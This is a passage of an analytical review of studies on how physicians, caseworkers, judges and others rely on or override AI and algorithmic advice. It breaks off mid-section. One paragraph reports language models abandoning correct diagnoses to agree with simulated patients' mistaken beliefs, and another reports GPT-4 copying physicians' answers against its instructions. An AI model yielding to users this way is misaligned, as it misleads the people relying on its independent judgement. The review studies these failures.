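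Both findings can be right. Confidential reports gave doctors little reason to change a diagnosis, whereas New York threatened not to pay. That would explain why the increase was so much larger in New York, but it is not proof. If the payment rule was the cause, the shift should have been concentrated among Medicaid patients, and the letter did not separate them from patients with other insurance. Coding practice very likely changed in New York, but how much of the change was dishonest is unknown.

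### When gaming pays

The incentive can be written as a simple comparison. Let *O* be what it costs the user to reject the advice openly, *q* the chance that someone discovers a false answer, and *F* the cost to the user if they do. Leaving conscience aside, a false answer pays when

*q* × *F* < *O*

At Aurora, nobody checked the reasons, but a false answer gained little because *O* was only the few seconds it took to dismiss a pop-up. At Brigham and Women's, the hospital's own records contained the laboratory result, so *q* was above zero. Under New York's rule, *O* was the payment for the procedure, and no laboratory result could contradict a diagnosis of unstable angina. Gaming should therefore increase when users control the input, the score has consequences for them, and nobody compares the input with independent data. The cases fit this prediction, but they differ in many other ways,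 and none of these studies randomly varied the consequences or the checking.

The comparison also implies that making advice harder to reject will encourage false answers unless checking improves too. Those false answers would make calibration harder to measure. A reviewer can later examine a case where a doctor overrode a warning, but if the doctor instead changes "headache" to "thunderclap headache", the log will record an appropriate order and no disagreement. The same problem could arise with officials who word the question for a chatbot or choose which scenarios a modelling team runs.

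Gupta and Raja suggest filling in data automatically from the patient's record, which removes the opportunity to enter a false result and saves the doctor typing. This works for a blood test but not for the character of a headache, or for an official's judgement of how urgent a situation is. For inputs like these, Aurora offers a useful model. Its software scored orders silently for eight months before anyone saw a pop-up, so it recorded the reasons doctors gave when they had nothing to gain from choosing one over another. An agency that did the same could see whether its staff's answers changed once the scores began to matter.

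## Physicians who consult chatbots

Doctors who order a scan at Aurora pick the reason from a menu, but those who consult a chatbot describe the case in their own words, and the answer depends on what they put in and leave out. Chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write fluent answers on almost any subject. Doctors choose when to ask a chatbot, which avoids the interruptions that make alerts so irritating, but a doctor who is confidently wrong may never ask. Chatbots also give reasons for their answers, and these can be plausible even when the answer is wrong.

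*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured text worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) interviewed German trainees in general practice, which is weaker evidence than the trials provide. One trainee said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer, and most had caught chatbots inventing facts or references. Yet some also described the fluent replies as persuasive, and three recalled cases where they had been at risk of being strongly swayed.

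### Good advice that physicians did not use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, run in late 2023. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4 model. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

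The physicians' median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Its lead over the physicians without ChatGPT was 16 points, though the interval is wide (2 to 30) because the researchers ran the model only three times on each case.

Goh and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the physicians had no training and typed whatever they liked. Five of the 25 physicians in the ChatGPT group had never used a language model before. If so, the physicians never got the good advice. But they may also have seen the right answer and rejected it, and total scores don't show which happened.

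*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice without having participants write prompts. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, worked on difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered alone, then saw a fixed suggestion from the newer GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

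In 178 cases, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers (48%) and left the other 93 wrong. Better prompting would not have helped with those 93, because the right diagnosis was already on the screen.

Only one of 69 answers that started out right became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 seem to be all the answers that started out right, including those where GPT-5 was right too. The result therefore shows that bad advice did little damage in this trial, where GPT-5 was usually right, but it doesn't measure how often these physicians would reject bad advice.

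### Who should judge first

In Goh's trial, physicians could consult the chatbot at any point. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, fixed the order. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 analyse the case, compare its analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis. The trial had 70 US physicians and used the same cases and scoring as Goh's. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using only conventional resources, and could then revise.

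Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 43 who started alone averaged 75% on their first answers. The results give an average of 87% for the AI alone, which is the right figure to compare with the physicians' averages and did not differ significantly from either group that used the AI. The abstract instead gives 90%, which appears to be the median of 89.5%, rounded.

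| | Model | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (average score) | GPT-4, custom instructions | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (right diagnosis in top three) | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement on Goh's result to the collaborative design rather than a better model. They may be right, but no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and their physicians had more experience with AI than Goh's. The 43 who answered first also got a second look at every case, which might have raised their scores a little even without advice.

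The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), on the decisions that matter most for the patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

When physicians answered before consulting the AI, the researchers could also measure how it changed their decisions. On a four-point scale for those same decisions, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13, so the consultations helped far more than they hurt. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for physicians who consulted the AI first, because those physicians never recorded an unaided answer.

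The usual worry about having the AI answer first is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first judgment one sees. Everett and colleagues suspect that anchoring occurred in their trial but did not measure it. Any anchoring would have raised scores there, because the AI averaged 87% and unaided physicians averaged 75%. It would lower scores when the AI is worse than the person it advises.

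Everett and colleagues did find anchoring in the other direction, where the AI anchored on physicians' answers. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was supposed to complete its own analysis before considering those answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of 29 such instances, the AI's own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen any answer, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers made this comparison after noticing the pattern, and the sample came from only two of the six cases, but the difference is very large.

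A second opinion is weak evidence if it was influenced by the first. Suppose a physician's diagnosis is right 60% of the time. If an independent AI agrees with 80% of the right diagnoses and 10% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance that the diagnosis is right to 92%. If an AI that has seen the diagnosis agrees with 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance only to 69%, though it looks the same to the physician.

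Newer models still yield to the people they talk to. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had language models act as the clinician while a simulated patient pressed a mistaken belief over three turns. When the belief was close to the true diagnosis, the models switched to it in 32.1% of conversations on average. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the patient's belief in 15.7% but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, often to something neither side had proposed at the start. Such sycophancy may be a bigger problem for an AI that advises officials, who outrank most of the people they consult.

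The AI's anchoring is easier to prevent than the physician's, since a hospital can withhold the physician's answer until the model has finished. It is probably best for the physician and the AI to judge the case separately and then compare answers. The kidney trial did roughly this, because its suggestions were fixed in advance. But its physicians still kept more than half of the wrong answers they could have corrected, perhaps because they had already committed to them. Judging first keeps people from copying the AI and leaves a record of what they thought, but it may make them more attached to their own mistakes. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger when the AI is often wrong.

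### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested what happens when the advice is bad. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

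Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a gap of 11.6 points, or 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which their top choice was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages include the three cases where both groups got sound advice. If physicians did equally well on those, the second group scored only about 62% on the cases with errors.

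Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but as in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, nobody worked without advice, so part of the drop may come from losing the benefit of good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Bentegeac and colleagues report that in an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Advice with errors in half the cases may therefore still have been better than none, though the physicians and perhaps the cases were different. Everyone in the planted-error trial had received 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, but it does show that the training was not enough to make bad advice harmless.

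As in the older studies, doctors would have made some of these mistakes anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see the suggestions in only about half of the consultations. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if it was visible and 39% if it was hidden. So most of the apparent copying was the doctor and the assistant making the same mistake independently, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. The assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis in the doctor's top three from 62% to 75%. The company that makes the assistant was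 involved in the study, and the doctors without it had no reference sources, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

One remedy is to flag the answers that may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

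The traffic light can help physicians pick out bad recommendations, which a general accuracy figure can't do. But an error that a researcher inserts into one model's answer is relatively easy for other models to catch. They may miss an error that comes from a misleading case or a gap in the medical literature, because they are likely to make the same error.

### A background checker in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried giving clinicians AI advice both on request and unprompted. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. In early 2024, Penda gave the officers a button that sent the patient's notes to a language model for feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often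 ignored correct feedback.

Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks it. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a possible safety problem. The clinician must read and acknowledge the warning but can keep their decision.

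Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick later because, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. By their standards, about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57% without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and its staff helped write it.

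At first the warnings had little effect. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded the warnings but did not show them. Penda then sped up the responses and adjusted the thresholds. It also appointed respected colleagues to coach others and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. Treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% less common afterwards. Coaching probably contributed, but the technical fixes came at around the same time.

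The physicians who rated these visits read records and never saw the patients. A clinician who has learned what turns the light green may write fuller notes without treating patients differently. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a more demanding check at two Nigerian clinics. Physicians on site examined the same patients and assessed the care plans without knowing which ones AI feedback had shaped.

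*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI Consult with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The trial followed patients for 14 days, and treatment failed for 2.2% of those with the tool and 2.0% of those without it. The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, so the analysis adjusted for clinic and clinician. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval (45% lower to 8% higher) includes no effect. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

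Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the records as better with the tool. But the trial found no improvement in the specific decisions it checked, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment. Individual patients may still have benefited. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

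The most useful evidence on reliance is an expert panel's review of 1,000 red warnings. The panel judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, whereas only 7% of the Seoul drug alerts suited the patient. Yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the red warnings, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these responses were unjustified.

So a high positive predictive value does not by itself get people to follow warnings. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because even appropriate advice may not be worth a busy clinician's time. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. The large share of partial responses probably results from the change from alerts to text, which let clinicians do the easiest part and skip the rest.

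A clinician who took a green tick as clearance would often have been wrong. In the earlier evaluation, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final check of treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. These figures are rough because physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

### Which findings may outlast the models

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and models have improved a lot since, so the scores for AI alone and the error rates at Penda come from software that a hospital would no longer choose. Findings about how physicians respond to advice should last longer. Physicians with GPT-4 in 2023 did worse than the model alone, and so did physicians with GPT-5 in the kidney trial. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. MedPage Today (2026) reports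 a rheumatology trial in which an EU-certified chatbot saved physicians time but did not make them more accurate.

If physicians keep rejecting about half of the corrections they are offered, better models will help them less than you would expect from the models' scores. The remaining errors will also be harder to study, because a trial with a very accurate model needs either thousands of cases or planted mistakes.

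Many of the physicians in Goh's trial had barely used a chatbot, whereas most US physicians now use AI at work. Physicians who have seen a model be right hundreds of times may accept more of its corrections and also copy more of its mistakes. Trials with newcomers can't show how large either change will be.

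## Caseworkers and judges with algorithmic advice

The kidney specialists accepted only about half of the corrections that GPT-5 offered them, and caseworkers seem to do much the same. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave chatbot suggestions to caseworkers who help poor households apply for food benefits. These caseworkers work for nonprofits in Los Angeles, so they advise applicants and don't decide claims. But like government caseworkers, they have to apply complicated rules to one person's circumstances.

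### Food-benefit questions in Los Angeles

Each of the 125 caseworkers answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the US food-benefit programme once called food stamps. The questions reflected common mistakes in real cases, so they were hard. One asked whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer depends on the client's age and disability status.

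Thirty-one caseworkers had no help and got 49% of the questions right. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question. It appeared gradually, like a chatbot's reply, but the researchers had written it into the test beforehand. This let them set how accurate each caseworker's "chatbot" was, from 53% to 100%.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Gain over working unaided |
|---|---|---|
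| 53% to 73% | 26 | 8 points |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 24 points |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 27 points |

The gains flattened as the chatbot improved. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right raised caseworkers' accuracy from 22% to only 65%, so they still got about a third of these questions wrong after being shown the right answer. They avoided roughly 55% of the mistakes they would have made without the chatbot, slightly more than the kidney specialists did.

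Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust, but the caseworkers didn't become warier as the chatbot got better. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement with it did not vary significantly with its quality. Someone who follows a fixed share of suggestions will fall further behind a chatbot the better it gets. The caseworkers also had almost no idea how good their chatbot was, since the correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04. Telling them its accuracy would probably have helped those with a perfect chatbot most, because they only needed to follow it more often.

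Caseworkers did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. On the 35 questions where at least some of them saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a suggestion, 73% with a right one and 20% with a wrong one. On the four easy questions in this set, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. That figure is rough because it comes from so few questions. It may also be too high, because the researchers classed a question as easy if the unaided group had done well on it, and some of that success was probably luck.

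These numbers show how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. If *a* is the share of its suggestions that are right, it helps on the 35 questions when

0.73 × *a* + 0.20 × (1 − *a*) > 0.38

which means *a* must be above about 34%. The bar is much higher on easy questions, where unaided caseworkers were right at least 75% of the time. Even if right suggestions brought them to 100%, the chatbot would have to be right on at least two-thirds of easy questions to break even. A real chatbot built for caseworkers in Los Angeles scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions in the study, so it would probably help overall. It could still do harm if many of its mistakes were on matters that caseworkers already understand.

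Participants in the experiment did not have to write prompts, and the real chatbot did worse when it had to answer in its own words (76% on a subset of the questions). More than a third of the participants failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted on the job too.

### Unemployment claims in Colorado

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI assistant with the state examiners who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker has quit and the employer gives a different account, an examiner sends one or both of them follow-up questions. The assistant suggested topics to ask about and drafted the questions, which the examiner could edit, delete or add to. Claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own systems, so the Stanford-led team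 trained a small open model instead of using a leading commercial one.

Eight examiners worked on a sample of 200 old claims, with the assistant in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called the assistant useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But six quality reviewers, who compared pairs of drafts without knowing how each had been written, found no clear difference in quality between drafts written with and without it. Examiners took four seconds less on average with the assistant, which could easily be chance, and asked slightly more questions (4.3 instead of 3.8).

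A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the assistant look like a success. Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions examiners had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred the drafts examiners wrote unaided during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer several explanations. The eight examiners in the trial may have been better than average, they had no backlog to clear, and they may have taken more care because they were in a study. Any of these could make a new tool look good in a pilot without a control group.

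The assistant may help weaker examiners. Two of the eight examiners said it often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Without it, their drafts were worse than their colleagues'. The result is statistically strong, but it comes from only two people, whom the researchers picked out based on their survey answers. Eight examiners are also too few to rule out a modest benefit for everyone.

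This trial can't show whether examiners relied on the assistant in the right cases, because a suggested question is rarely just right or wrong. All eight examiners said it was important to edit the drafts. On hard claims, they spent as much time editing as they saved on writing.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials might also accept advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants evaluating teachers saw a prediction of one teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted the other evidence about that teacher.

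Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, and a second experiment found the same. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as an absence of automation bias. But the result shows only that people did not defer *more* to the algorithm than to a person, and they may have deferred too much to both. Similarly, physicians given wrong advice did about equally badly whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

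The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

The participants in both experiments were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with civil servants, they again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but the selective adherence did not reappear. They suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but officials may simply differ from the public, as other professional groups do. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example,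 West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the general public.

So there is good reason to look for selective adherence among officials, but this research did not find it. Some evidence from real decisions comes from Virginia, where judges receive a risk score when they sentence certain offenders. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on when those judges departed from the score's advice. Departures tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants, which would fit selective adherence. But the judges knew things about each case that the researchers did not, so bias is not the only possible explanation.

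### How often judges override risk scores

Most risk scores in US courts simply add up points for factors such as a defendant's age, criminal record and pending charges to predict whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. In one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six scores used before trial had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The first Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, so the court scores are only somewhat better at distinguishing people who will have the predicted outcome from those who won't.

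Judges often override algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They rejected 54% of recommendations to detain someone but only 12% of recommendations to release. Because the software recommended release in about five cases out of six, judges overrode it to detain someone roughly as often as to release someone.

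Agreement in the other 82% of cases does not prove that judges relied on the recommendation. Defendants near the cutoff provide better evidence. The share released fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examined bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with a recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%.

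Several things predict when a judge will override:

- **The defendant's record and charges.** In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges released against advice had fewer past arrests than those they detained, and more often faced drug or traffic charges.
- **Personal circumstances.** Defendants whom judges detained against advice were more likely to be homeless or to live out of state. In Virginia, age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient departures.
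- **Elections.** Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

From their review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on judges' decisions, and they see no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. However, more than half of the 22 studies in one meta-analysis they cite had a serious risk of bias, and nearly all the good evidence comes from a few tools in the United States.

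A randomized field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, possibly the only one of its kind, covered 1,891 cases and found no significant difference in errors when the judge saw a risk score. This result is easy to overinterpret. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part. That judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone alike might ignore a score that is available only half the time, in which case the trial would understate the score's effect when a court uses it for everyone. The trial could not test this hypothesis about judges' behaviour.

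### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers can't easily tell whether these overrides are mistakes, because court records show how defendants behaved only if the judge released them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem.

Suppose a score recommends release for 100 defendants. The judge releases 80 of them, and 12 of those 80 (15%) fail, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. She detains the other 20 because their files mention threats to a witness. If she is right about them and 8 of the 20 would have failed, following the score would have led to 20 failures in 100, or 20%. But a researcher who assumes that the 20 were like the 80 will put the score's failure rate at 15% and conclude that her caution achieved nothing. If she detained the 20 for irrelevant reasons and none of them would have failed, the true rate is 12%, and the same assumption makes the score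 look worse than it is.

Assumptions about the missing outcomes can change the whole conclusion. In the mid-Atlantic data, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm can be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing judges. Which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on shift, so different judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them. If one judge releases nearly everybody with a low score, the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to the true rate for the whole low-score group. Where no judge releases everybody, the researchers extend the trend across judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if one did.

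They then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate if it released the same share of defendants

Holding the release rate fixed separates poor judgement from leniency. A lenient judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the score will have a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge released riskier people than the algorithm would have.

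Judges may also have goals the score ignores. At sentencing, a judge can legitimately consider punishment and deterrence, so departing from a prediction of reoffending is not necessarily an error. Bail is easier to study because the law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who cared much more about violence than about missed court dates might still look unskilled by the overall measure, but Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only new violent offences.

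### The judges who beat the score

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random. The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

Most of these judges would therefore have made more accurate decisions by following the score, even though it is crude. This under-reliance resembles what happened in Seoul, where physicians overrode almost exactly the right number of drug alerts but picked the wrong ones. The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the score at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike on paper, so a court could not have told the two groups apart by monitoring override rates.

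The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that was not in the score. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes, so the researchers could read most of what the judges had read. The skilled judges made good use of the extra details in the report. The others gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to recent events. They were much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence.

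In a survey, skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when they set bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar years of experience, but skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Courts could not reliably limit overrides to the skilled judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, even with more than three years of cases. The researchers can estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but not reliably which ones. An agency whose officials make fewer decisions, or don't learn the outcomes, would find it even harder to identify the skilled ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts matter, though they did not test whether this works.

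Always deferring to the score can also be a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of the Wisconsin trial in which the score's recommendations had a higher error rate than the judge alone, because they called for cash bail too often. Whether overrides help depends on the score as well as the judge, so a judge whose overrides made decisions worse with one tool might make better decisions by overriding another.

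### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence of officials who override algorithmic advice in the right cases. The county's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and the screeners decide which ones to investigate. They risk burdening a family with an unnecessary investigation or missing a danger that could be fatal. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the county's software estimates how likely an investigation is to end with the child being removed from home.

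After the county introduced the software, a technical fault caused it to show the wrong score for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. The workers changed their decisions once they had the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval.

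The fault also let the researchers avoid the problem of unseen outcomes. They could compare the score on the screen with the one the software should have produced, without knowing what happened to each child. The judges and the Los Angeles caseworkers were in somewhat different situations. The judges were overriding a score that worked as designed, and the caseworkers had little besides their own knowledge of the rules to check a suggestion against.

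*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that call workers drew on experience and outside information to send some cases for investigation despite low scores. If a fault makes a score far too low, it may conflict with what the caller has just described. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins could likewise check a delayed sepsis alert against the patient's condition.

However, the benchmark is limited because a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and we can't learn from the malfunction how well workers catch that kind of mistake. Such mistakes may be harder to notice, because the facts that mislead the software may mislead the worker too. Workers overrode scores more often when the software had malfunctioned, but their overrides may not all have been right. If the county had acted on the scores automatically, no worker could have stopped the faulty ones.

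## Military identification tasks under time pressure

Unlike child-welfare screeners, who can compare a score with what the caller has just told them, an air-defence crew may have only a few readings on a screen and a minute or two to decide. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use advice on a hurried military task. The survey experiment covered about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

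### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they saw only part of the aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

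In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained on this task or still being tested and trained. The advice was right only about half the time under both descriptions.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it doesn't measure over-reliance. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to a supposedly well-trained adviser.

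Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI are the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. The study's accuracy data are more informative about calibration. Among participants who had done badly when practicing the task, the share of AI-prompted switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased, though few participants were at the high end of that range.

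### The West Point cadets

In 2025, researchers repeated the test with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), against 9.0% for the comparison group (143 of 1,592). In a statistical model restricted to trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

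Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The description had no effect on the matched public sample and only a slight effect on the full sample of 9,000. Because the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, paying attention to it did not help the cadets. Outside the experiment, paying attention to testing would help officials if what they hear about a system's testing is true.

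It is less clear why cadets resisted wrong advice better. They had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the matched public sample, and people who recognize an aircraft have a reason to reject wrong advice about it. A gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but a score out of five measures skill too crudely for the adjustment to remove the whole effect of skill.

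The two surveys were also three years apart. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter because the task requires no technical knowledge. But chatbots came into wide use between 2022 and 2025, and experience with AI affected switching in the original experiment. The cadets were mostly men at a single American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had more women than men. With so many differences, the comparison can't show that military training was the cause.

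### What the 45% figure counts

The West Point study also reports "algorithm aversion", which it defines as rejecting correct advice from the AI, in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets'. It concludes that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice, but the published counts don't support this conclusion.

The number of trials gives the problem away:

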